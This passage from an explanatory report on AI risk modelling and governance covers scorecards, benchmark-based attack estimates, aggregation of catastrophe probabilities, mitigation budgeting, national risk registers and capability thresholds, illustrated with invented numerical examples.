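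Assessors assign each scenario to one of six severity levels and to a likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they examine one another's reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate. A spreadsheet then produces a report card with combined estimates for different dimensions of risk, a grid showing the number of scenarios at each level of likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning.

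Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a search, but it makes the estimates less precise. If a likelihood band runs from 1% to 10% and a severity band from $10 million to $100 million, a scenario's expected harm could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. The rule of choosing the highest reasonable estimate also pushes many entries upwards, and the excess accumulates when they are added together. The spreadsheet was an early version that users had only begun to test, so there is little evidence yet that two teams would reach similar results for the same system.

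### From test scores to attacks

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure what their models can do. A benchmark score doesn't show how many attacks will succeed, so estimating risk requires a way to connect the two. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, and several co-authors proposed one in 2025, and Jackson and colleagues summarise it.

The analysts first choose representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and method. They use past incidents to estimate a baseline without the new AI system: how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then look at the system's benchmark results and judge how it would change each figure.

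In the hospital example, the experts might learn that a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. They conclude that it would raise the chance of entry from 30% to 40% and the chance of a shutdown, once the attackers are inside and hidden, from 20% to 30%. It would not help attackers stay hidden. They also expect 30 attempts a year instead of 20, because less skilled people could take part. Each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%, and the expected harm is 30 × 0.06 × 50 = $90 million a year. The marginal risk from the model is therefore $60 million a year.

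Experts rarely know such probabilities exactly, so the analysts ask them for a range and fit a curve showing which values in it are more plausible. A computer draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range for the annual damage instead of a single figure.

A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks, using the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. It found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack it modelled, in some scenarios by improving the attackers' skills and in others by letting them attack more often or making it easier for beginners to start. The reason for the increase affects an office's choice of remedy, since limits on how much one customer can use a model do more against frequent attacks than against a single skilled one.

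The least reliable step is the judgement used to convert a test score into a probability. Few people understand both hospital networks and AI, so the SaferAI team also asked language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement with human estimates in some studies, but point out that the method is circular because it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems.

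### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the experts' average figures for the three steps can give the wrong answer, even if each average is right. Suppose the experts aren't sure how skilled the model is. The probabilities for the three steps are 20%, 30% and 10% if it is weak, and 60%, 70% and 50% if it is strong. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 40%, 50% and 30%, as before. But a weak model completes the chain in 0.6% of attempts and a strong one in 21%, so the average is 10.8%, rather than the 6% found by multiplying the averages. The expected harm is therefore $162 million a year instead of $90 million.

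The error arises because one unknown, the model's skill, affects every step. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. One reason is that accounting for connections between inputs takes more work. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten inputs has 45.

A Bayesian network makes the connections explicit. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from "skill of the model" to each of the three steps, and gives each step a table of its probabilities at each skill level. The analyst can also update the estimate with new evidence. If a test shows the model getting into a computer network, the probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 75%, because a strong model gets in three times as often as a weak one. The estimated chance that a new attempt will complete all three steps then rises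 from 10.8% to about 16%.

Krystal Jackson and other researchers have proposed such a network for AI-enabled cyberattacks. It includes the defenders' measures and is meant to show whether a threat has crossed a risk threshold. One drawback of the method is that the tables grow quickly, since a step that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. Another is that a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers changing their tactics in response to a new defence and defenders responding in turn.

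### What the models lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses methods that several of its authors designed, which makes their list of weaknesses more credible than their belief that the approach is worth developing. The experts at their workshop complained mostly about data, validation and coverage.

Benchmark scores can mislead, because developers can train models to do well on a particular test, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Incident records are also limited, because databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't mention whether attackers used AI, and estimates of the damage from one incident can vary widely between sources. Attacks made without AI, which serve as the baseline, are becoming rarer. Once most attackers use AI for a given task, nobody will have recent records for comparison, and researchers will have to measure AI's effect in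 experiments with volunteers.

An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial of novices attempting a hacking task with and without an AI system could confirm or correct one step in the chain. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer. If doubling the cost of a shutdown makes little difference to a decision, they needn't refine that estimate further. Neither check can show that the whole model is right.

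No set of scenarios covers everything that could happen. The workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds because they count only the modeled scenarios. This holds only if the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high, and panels of risk specialists tend to give high probabilities to extreme events. A risk model's total could therefore be too low because of missing scenarios or too high because of pessimistic experts, and an analyst has no reliable way to tell which error is larger.

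Jackson and colleagues covered only cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control. They left out questions specific to job losses and biased algorithms, where harm builds up through many ordinary decisions and there may be no single attack to divide into steps.

### Estimating disasters that nobody has seen

American insurers regularly have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one official exercise, each company estimates what it would have to pay if a radioactive car bomb went off in Atlanta. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar routine for AI.

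One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the points at which somebody could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing risks, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its figures for events that have already happened, publishes both the story and the estimates, and commissions another story. For each type of event *k*, the underwriters supply a yearly frequency λₖ and an average loss ξₖ, and the expected loss per year is the sum

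λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

In the hospital example, ordinary attacks succeed 1.8 times a year and cost $50 million each, or $90 million a year. Suppose a writer imagines an attack that closes hospitals nationwide, and the underwriters expect it once in 100 years at a cost of $20 billion. It adds 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million a year, which raises the total to $290 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who skips this exercise underestimates the total. If the analyst had a 25% chance of thinking of the national attack without it, the average shortfall is 0.75 × $200 million = $150 million. But they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate rather than the true risk, and they assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. The shortfall is therefore what an office would miss if the underwriters were right, which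 nobody can check for an event that has never happened.

Separating writers from underwriters is the more persuasive part of the proposal. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and people who did not write the story have less reason to defend it. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the possibility that underwriters are too anxious. One inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban a system without good reason, especially in the early rounds, when few other estimates would balance it. They accept that the best way to test the idea would be to try it.

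### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A risk model produces one estimate at a time, and officials will want to know what several estimates amount to together. The five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations in the Delphi survey can serve as an example. Three of them had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and two had an 11% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the five are connected:

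| Connection between the five risks | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as far as possible | The largest single probability | 12% |
| They are independent | 1 − (0.88³ × 0.89²) = 1 − 0.54 | 46% |
| They are mutually exclusive | 12 + 12 + 12 + 11 + 11 | 58% |

If the risks coincide, the less likely catastrophes happen only when the more likely ones do, so the total is 12%. If they are independent, each has an 88% or 89% chance of not happening. Multiplying these gives a 54% chance that none happens, and so a 46% chance that at least one does. If they are mutually exclusive, no two can occur together, so the probabilities add up to 58%. Provided the five estimates are right, the total must be between 12% and 58%, however the risks are connected.

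Independence is also an assumption, so the 46% figure is not more reliable just because it lies between the other two. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not assess the joint probability of the 18 risks that reached at least 10% under business as usual, and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. Treating those 18 risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the researchers did not ask any expert to estimate this figure.

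Correlation between catastrophes usually makes it less likely that at least one happens, but more likely that several happen together. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance of an all-out race between AI developers. Each of five catastrophes has a 40% chance of happening if there is a race and a 5% chance if there isn't, so each has a 12% chance overall (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05). The chance of at least one is about 37%, compared with 47% if all five were independent. The chance of three or more is 6.4%, compared with 1.4% if they were independent. An office that looked only at the chance of at least one would wrongly conclude that the race made the world safer.

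The 58% is also the expected number of catastrophes, 0.58, because averages add up even when the events aren't independent. Expected harms add up in the same way, which makes them easier to combine than probabilities. This works only if no harm is listed twice and no harm makes another worse.

### Overlaps, causes and cascades

The survey's categories overlap, which breaks the rule against listing a harm twice. If half of the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks comes from events that also appear under dangerous capabilities, counting those events once lowers the expected number of catastrophes across the five risks from 0.58 to 0.52. Overlap, where one disaster appears under two categories, differs from correlation, where two separate disasters happen together.

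Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, because an assessor who can find the same danger through two categories is less likely to miss it. They also let assessors link a scenario to broader categories of harm, so that different readers can see the results that matter to them. But adding up the categories may count some scenarios more than once, so it is safer to add up the scenarios themselves, counting each one once.

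A list of risks can also mix causes with outcomes. Competition between developers causes harm through other risks on the list, so the calculation should treat it as a condition that changes their probabilities, as in the example above, rather than add it as a sixth item. Dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem because they are a hazard rather than a harm.

Adding expected harms assumes that one harm does not make another worse, which is false for cascades. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance of a hospital shutdown costing $50 million and a 10% chance of a power cut costing $500 million. The expected harms add up to $55 million. But if both happen together, the hospitals' generators run out of fuel and the damage reaches $1.5 billion. If attackers always strike both targets at once, the expected harm is $150 million, nearly three times the simple sum.

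Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors a set of "propagation operators", which describe how harm can spread or grow. In one example, a diagnostic system makes small errors that disadvantage one group of patients. The errors accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar systems with the same bias, and doctors adapt their practice to rely on these systems. An assessor who estimated the harm at one hospital and multiplied it by the number of hospitals would miss the change in doctors' practice, which makes the errors harder to notice and reverse. The operators help assessors think of such effects, but assessors still have to use judgement to estimate the size of most effects on society.

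### Rare losses that dominate the total

Some kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning extreme cases are rare but so large that a single one can exceed all the others combined. In the hospital example, the underwriters expect the national attack once in 100 years, and it accounts for $200 million of the $290 million total. If they expected it once in 50 years, the total would be $490 million, and if they expected it once in 200 years, the total would be $190 million. Ordinary attacks, for which there are good records, hardly affect the result.

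Past records give little warning of this. Even if the estimate of once in 100 years is right, ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no national attack. An analyst who used only those records would put the expected harm at about $90 million and would seem to be right year after year.

Carpenter and colleagues can include very large losses in their framework, but they assume that the average loss is finite. If the frequency of disasters falls too slowly as their size increases, the average is infinite and there is no expected total to report. The survey has a related problem because its top level starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit. A 12% chance of a catastrophe could therefore refer mostly to disasters that kill about a million people, or include some that kill a large part of humanity.

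### When a total helps

A total is most useful for comparing two situations with the same model. Suppose better monitoring would halve the attackers' chance of staying hidden. If the model's steps are independent, the monitoring would prevent $45 million of expected harm from ordinary attacks each year. If they all depend on the model's skill, as in the Bayesian network, it would prevent $81 million. Monitoring that costs $20 million is worth buying in either case, so the office doesn't need to know which version is right. At $60 million, it is worth buying only in the second case, so the office would need to find out. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that several imperfect models can be useful together. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same ranking of possible safeguards, an office can choose a safeguard with some confidence.

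Totals also work for frequent losses measured in the same unit, such as card fraud and false insurance claims, as long as each case is counted only once. There are enough cases to check the estimate every year, and an office needs the sum to decide how much to set aside for compensation.

For the five risks in the survey, separate estimates are safer than a total. The risks share no unit of harm, their categories overlap, and nobody has measured how they are connected. Each also needs a different response, so a single figure of 46% would not help an official decide what to do. A total can also hide an important change. If the chance of an environmental catastrophe fell by five percentage points and the chance of a weapons catastrophe rose by five, the sum would stay at 58%.

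Separate estimates can mislead in the opposite direction. Twenty risks with a 1% chance each may all look tolerable, but if they are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will happen. An office that publishes separate estimates should also give the lowest and highest possible chance that at least one will happen (here, 1% and 20%) and describe any common cause that could set off several at once.

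## How does a ranking become a plan of response?

An office that has estimated its risks still has to decide what to pay for. Money reduces harm only through particular measures, and there may be no good measure against the largest risk, so that risk is not necessarily the best place to start.

### A budget of ten units

Suppose an office has 10 units of money and faces three invented risks, with one available measure against each.

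| Risk | Expected harm | Cost of the measure | Reduction | Harm averted | Harm averted per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 50% | 20 | 4.0 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 60% | 12 | 2.4 |

If the office starts with the largest risk, it spends the whole budget on A and averts 5 units of harm. If it starts with the measure that averts the most harm per unit of cost, it funds the measures against B and C and averts 32. The measure against A would have to cut that risk by 32%, rather than 5%, to avert as much harm.

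Dividing the money in proportion to the size of each risk also does badly here. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate effort this way. A would get 6.25 units of money, B 2.5 and C 1.25. Even if the office could buy part of a measure and get a proportionate share of its effect, it would avert only about 16 units of harm.

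Choosing by harm averted per unit of cost can also go wrong when the office has to buy each measure whole or not at all. Suppose a fourth measure costs 6 and averts 25, or about 4.2 per unit. The office would buy it first and couldn't afford anything else with the remaining 4 units. It would avert 25 instead of the 32 it could avert with other measures, so it should compare combinations of measures before choosing.

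Risk A remains after the office has paid to address B and C. The office can monitor it, accept it, transfer the cost to an insurer, or forbid the activity that causes it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk with no workable remedy may call for restricting deployment, pausing the development of the most advanced models, or helping society adapt.

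The office can also pay for research. If 5 units of research had a 30% chance of finding a very cheap way to halve A, the expected benefit would be about 0.3 × 50 = 15 units, more than the measure against C offers. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore deserve a large share of the research budget and a small share of the rest of the budget.

### Information beyond severity

The example works because the office knows what each measure costs and achieves. For real AI risks, the office needs at least six kinds of information that a severity score leaves out. The Delphi survey of 272 experts is the most detailed ranking available, but it provides little of that information.

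| Information | Why it matters to the plan | What the Delphi survey offers |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Some risks hardly respond to any known measure | A hint, from the fall in estimates under "pragmatic mitigations" |
| Cost | Money spent on one measure is not available for another | Nothing |
| Side effects | A filter that blocks questions about viruses also hinders vaccine researchers | Nothing |
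| Urgency | Some measures work only before a certain event, such as the theft of a model | Estimates for one five-year period |
| Reversibility | An office can lift a bad rule, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded | No separate rating |
| Who can act | The office may have no power over the people who cause the risk | Only indirect evidence, from the ratings of responsibility |

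Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked perceived danger and did not weigh the costs and benefits of dealing with it.

Urgency can change which of two good measures should come first. Suppose one averts 12 units of harm whenever an office adopts it, and another averts 10, but only if work starts this year. If the office can adopt only one measure a year, it should take the weaker one first and the stronger one next year, provided that the delay does little harm.

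Who can act on a risk matters most when the risk crosses borders. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not, the world may still be at risk. A national regulator could correctly rank such a risk first and still do more good by spending its money on the third- or fourth-ranked risk, while diplomats work on the first.

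### Databases of measures

Researchers have started to catalogue the measures themselves. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks. It sorted them much as the MIT team had sorted risks, except that it built its first categories from four of the frameworks instead of adapting an existing scheme. The final taxonomy has four categories (governance, technical security, operations and transparency) with 23 subcategories, and 98% of the measures fit into it.

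The 98% means the categories are broad enough to cover what people have proposed, but it isn't evidence that any of the proposals works. The taxonomy sorts measures by the stage of an AI system's life and by what they act on, so an official who wants to reduce fraud can't find the relevant measures by looking up "fraud".

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the taxonomy for relying on published literature, and extends it with measures that organisations took after real AI incidents. This is useful because a framework can recommend a measure that nobody has managed to carry out. But a record of what a company did after a failure doesn't show that the measure helped. Somebody would have to compare the company with similar ones that did something else. Incident records also contain nothing about responses to catastrophes that have not happened.

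The MIT AI Risk Repository now has a companion database of AI laws and policies, which users can filter by risk and by the type of organisation covered. An office could use it to find highly ranked risks that few laws address. The number of laws is only a starting point, since one law enforced by inspectors may reduce a risk more than ten declarations would.

The budget example depends on the reduction each measure achieves and its cost, but none of these sources gives those figures. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to rate measures for effectiveness and tractability. For frequent harms, a direct trial would be quicker. For example, a bank could require staff at half its branches to call customers back before large transfers, then compare losses from voice-cloning fraud between the two halves.

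### Measures that lower several risks at once

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and use it for fraud, propaganda or cyberattacks. Securing the weights therefore reduces several risks at once. Saeri and colleagues say the same of training a model to behave as intended, filtering what users ask, and checking what the model produces.

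A ranking organised by risk can make such a measure look less valuable than it is. Suppose that securing the weights costs 5 units and cuts A by 4%, B by 20% and C by 25%. It averts 4 units of harm from A, 8 from B and 5 from C. Against B or C alone, it is much weaker than the measure the office already has, so an official responsible for either risk would reject it. Yet it averts 17 units across all three risks, more than the 12 averted by the measure against C.

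The combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the parts, because two measures can't both prevent the same harm. Once the office has halved B, securing the weights removes 20% of the remaining 20 units, or 4 instead of 8. The best pair then looks like this:

| Package (cost 10) | From A | From B | From C | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against B and C | 0 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Measure against B, plus secure weights | 4 | 24 | 5 | 33 |

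Securing the weights beats the original plan by one unit, and only because it slightly reduces A, the largest risk. If it cut A by 2% instead of 4%, the original plan would be better. The case for a shared measure can therefore depend on a small change in a very large risk, which is usually the hardest effect to measure.

Weight security doesn't help when developers publish a model's weights or when people misuse a model through its official service. It won't stop AI from displacing workers, and it could add to the concentration of power by keeping the strongest models in a few hands. For such risks, Saeri and colleagues recommend competition policy and labour protections. Relying on one safeguard for many risks is also dangerous, because a single theft would raise all of them at once.

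Other shared measures reduce the damage after something goes wrong. A hospital with its own generators and paper records is safer whether criminals, a foreign state or a faulty update shuts down its network. An office can justify paying for the generators even if it can't estimate how likely each cause is.

### Matching the strategy to the kind of risk

Harm averted per unit of cost is a good guide only when the office can estimate both. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, proposed three strategies for risks that differ in what makes them hard to manage:

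- A risk-based strategy suits risks that scientists can estimate reasonably well. The office sets limits and pays for the measures that reduce expected harm the most.
- A precautionary strategy suits risks with deep uncertainty. The office moves in small steps, contains possible damage, and keeps the ability to turn back.
- A discursive strategy suits risks where people disagree about what the facts mean or how much they matter. The office brings the affected groups together to discuss what is acceptable and to build trust in the decision.

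The choice of strategy in this scheme depends on more than probability and damage. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, also list criteria including how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how long it takes to appear, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. Risks with an extreme value on one or more criteria fall into six classes named after figures in Greek myth.

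| Class | Main feature | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large damage, low probability | Nuclear power, dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Sudden changes in the climate system | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible effects | Some human interventions in the environment | Precautionary |
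| Cassandra | High probability and damage, after a long delay | Loss of biodiversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low damage according to experts, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

Voice-cloning fraud is a comparatively well-measured AI risk, because banks count cases and losses. It resembles car accidents, which Klinke and Renn leave out of the six classes because each accident does limited damage and the toll comes from widespread use. Probability times damage is an adequate guide for such routine risks, so the office can rank anti-fraud measures by losses prevented per unit of cost.

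Loss of control over a highly capable AI system fits Pythia because experts disagree about both its probability and its severity. Under a precautionary strategy, a developer would keep a tested way to shut a new system down, run it first in isolation, and then give it access to tools and networks in stages. An AI-assisted biological attack is closer to Cyclops because past pandemics give some idea of the damage. The office can therefore justify stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment without knowing how likely an attack is.

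Two people can accept the same test results for live facial recognition, including the error rate for each ethnic group, and still disagree about whether the police should be able to identify everyone in a crowd. Klinke and Renn call this kind of disagreement over values ambiguity. Their own example is pesticide residues in food, which most analysts consider a very small danger to health although many people demand strict rules. Better software would not end the dispute over facial recognition, because some opponents would object even more to a system that never made a mistake. A parliament or a citizens' panel therefore has to decide what the police may do.

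People may disagree about which class a risk belongs to, and this is the scheme's weak point. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy would call it a Medusa and recommend reassuring the public. Someone else may think it is almost certain but will arrive slowly, and would call it a Cassandra and try to make governments pay attention. "Medusa" is also a poor label for the objection to facial recognition, because that objection is a political judgement and the label is meant for fears that experts don't share.

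Most AI risks also contain more than one kind of difficulty. A bank may have to analyse its customers' calls to detect cloned voices. Even if the losses from fraud are easy to count, how much of this monitoring customers should accept is a question of values. The scheme is most useful for dividing a risk into such parts and choosing a suitable procedure for each, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend on any of them.

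### AI in national risk registers

The UK government publishes an external version of its National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains how officials score them.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They place its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood estimate covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the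 environment. For instance, officials rate a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen as catastrophic in impact and 5% to 25% likely.

AI has no such score. The register's grid covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately. *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025), the government's first assessment of this kind, includes AI among 26 chronic risks, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance.

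The UK Government considers probability scores less effective for chronic risks such as AI because these risks are continuous and affect whole systems. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped which risks were likely to affect one another. AI enters the scored register indirectly. Whenever the register is updated, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. AI can, for example, make cyberattacks faster and let less skilled people launch them. An AI-assisted attack on a water company would therefore raise the score of a cyber risk rather than change an entry for AI.

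This avoids inventing a probability for something as broad as "AI", but it also means that a minister can't compare AI with flooding, or see whether officials think the danger has grown since last year. The chronic label also fits gradual risks, such as growing dependence on a few technology companies, better than the risk of a highly capable system escaping human control, which could happen in a day. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

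A risk's place in either document does not automatically determine the response to it. The guide to the register says that common scales help organisations set priorities, and the government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams to prepare for consequences that many risks share. The chronic risk assessment lists possible measures against each risk but warns that these "may not represent current government policy".

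It does give organisations a procedure for making their own plans. They pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which these combine. In one example, which combines AI, cyberattacks and a shortage of skilled staff, firms face spreading ransomware designed with AI and can't hire enough people to defend themselves. Participants trace the consequences for up to 20 years, then propose things to change now, ways to cope, opportunities to use, activities to continue and activities to end. They choose their top three interventions and consider the cost of each and how to measure its success. This process adds much of the information that a severity score lacks, although the choice still depends on the group's judgement.

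US intelligence agencies, by contrast, have traditionally described threats in prose in their annual threat assessments instead of placing them on a grid. The assessment published on 18 March 2026 was the first to have a section on technological challenges, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) by BISI, a British research institute. BISI writes that the assessment presents AI as a main component of national power in a contest between states, and expects it to put pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research and its investment in AI and chips. A government that sees falling behind a rival as the chief danger may thus respond by building more AI, which could make a race between developers worse.

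### Do small and slow harms lose out?

Critics of ranking worry that an office will spend year after year on the top few risks and neglect lower-ranked harms, especially those that affect small groups or build up slowly.

Slow harms are at a disadvantage in the expert rankings. Saeri and colleagues note that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change reaching the upper levels of the severity scale. The five-year horizon also puts slow harms at a disadvantage. Suppose a slow harm, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, causes 1 unit of damage in the first year and doubles annually. It causes 31 units over five years, less than risk B in the budget example, but 1,023 over ten. Klinke and Renn's Cassandra class describes the same problem, since people tend to ignore even a probable and serious harm when it is far enough in the future.

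Defenders of ranking can reply that the problem is ranking by size, not ranking itself. The office in the budget example pays to reduce C, its smallest risk, because the measure is cheap and works well. A low position in the Delphi ranking also doesn't mean that a risk is negligible, since the experts gave even the lowest of the 24 more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. An office that refuses to set priorities still has a limited budget, which may then go to whichever harm has the most effective lobbyists or was most recently in the news.

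These replies help with small harms that are cheap to fix, but less with harms that affect few people and cost a lot to prevent. If speech-recognition software at a benefits office fails 2,000 people with a rare speech disorder, fixing it may never be a priority when harms are ranked by harm averted per unit of cost. Their strongest protection is a legal right to equal treatment, which they can enforce wherever their problem ranks. A separate equality regulator with its own budget also helps, because it doesn't have to compete for money with work on cyberattacks.

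For slow harms, the office can rank risks over both five and twenty years and investigate those that rank much higher over twenty. Giving chronic risks their own assessment, as Britain does, also helps keep them from being overlooked in favour of floods and power cuts, but it doesn't guarantee funding. Reserving part of the budget does, and the office can estimate what it would give up by doing so. In the example, reserving 5 of the 10 units for slow harms means giving up the measure against C, which would avert 12 units of harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much the office values preventing harm in 2040 compared with next year, and a ranking of risks can't determine that.

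## How is a red line derived from an estimate of risk?

Some risks remain after an office has bought every measure it can afford, and it may decide to forbid the activity behind one of them. It then has to say where the prohibition begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed working backwards from a limit on harm. With a test added at the end, the derivation has four steps:

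1. Choose a risk threshold, the most harm that people will tolerate.
2. Build a risk model of how an AI system could cause that harm.
3. Use the model to find the capability at which expected harm would exceed the threshold.
4. Choose a test that detects this capability, and set the limit low enough to give warning before a system reaches it.

The result is a capability threshold, which becomes a red line if the rule forbids developers to go further even with added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it, because they considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. A year later, researchers at Berkeley applied similar thinking to less physical harms. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), proposed thresholds for risks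 that include deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### A worked example

Suppose that attackers in a country of 70 million people try 50 times a year to release a dangerous pathogen. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. These figures are invented. On average, one attack succeeds every 20 years, and the expected harm is 50 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 500 deaths a year.

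The government decides that a new AI model may add at most 100 expected deaths a year, bringing the total to at most 600. If the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same, the highest tolerable chance of success is 600 ÷ (50 × 10,000) = 0.12%. The model's uplift factor, the multiple by which it raises attackers' chance of success, may therefore be at most 1.2.

This limit depends heavily on the number of attempts:

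| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Highest tolerable chance of success | Highest tolerable uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with or without the model | 500 | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| The model raises them from 50 to 55 | 500 | 0.109% | 1.09 |
| The model raises them from 50 to 60 | 500 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| The model raises them from 50 to 100 | 500 | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 5, with or without the model | 50 | 0.3% | 3.0 |
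| 500, with or without the model | 5,000 | 0.102% | 1.02 |

If the model leads to ten more attempts a year, it uses up the whole allowance without making any attacker more skilful. A laboratory test that measures only skill would miss this. The last two rows assume that the original count was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and intelligence agencies might well be that uncertain. Across those two rows, the limit ranges from a tripling of the chance of success to an increase of 2%.

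The government could avoid this by tolerating a 20% increase in harm instead of 100 deaths. The uplift limit would then be 1.2 regardless of the number of attempts, as long as the model doesn't change that number. But the government would be tolerating somewhere between 10 and 1,000 extra deaths, and nobody would know how many.

### Testing with a margin

No experiment could directly detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, because by the usual statistical standards it would need about 430,000 volunteers in each of two groups, one with the AI model and one without. Testers can instead divide the attack into stages and test each stage with harmless tasks that require similar skills. If there are three stages, each with a 10% chance of success, a model that raises one of them to 12% raises the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.12%, which is the full increase allowed. Detecting the change in that one stage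 would still take about 3,800 volunteers per group.

A trial with 100 volunteers per group would reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 25%. That is an uplift factor of 2.5, which in this example means 750 extra deaths a year. So a small trial that finds "no significant difference" can't show that a model is below the limit. A cautious regulator would ask for evidence that the highest plausible uplift is below 1.2, and would treat a model as over the limit until the developer supplied that evidence.

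The margin also has to allow for changes after the test, since users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. If such changes could add 0.1 to the uplift factor before the next test, the developer has to stop at 1.1.

The baseline used to measure an increase in risk also matters. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a new model with their own previous model or with a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step looks small while the total risk keeps rising. In the example, if five successive models each multiplied the previous chance of success by 1.2, the chance would end up about 2.5 times as high. Each model would pass a test against its predecessor, yet the expected deaths would rise by about 740 a year.

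### Tolerable risk in other industries

Other industries have long used numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators generally must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

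A regulator can't simply copy these figures for AI, because few people live near a nuclear plant, while a widely available AI model could put a whole population at risk. If each of the country's 70 million people faced an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 7,000 deaths a year. The 100 extra deaths in the example amount to a risk of about 1.4 in a million per person, only slightly above the level that the British nuclear industry treats as broadly acceptable. But that average doesn't reflect that the deaths would come in disasters of 10,000 at a time, which many people fear more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

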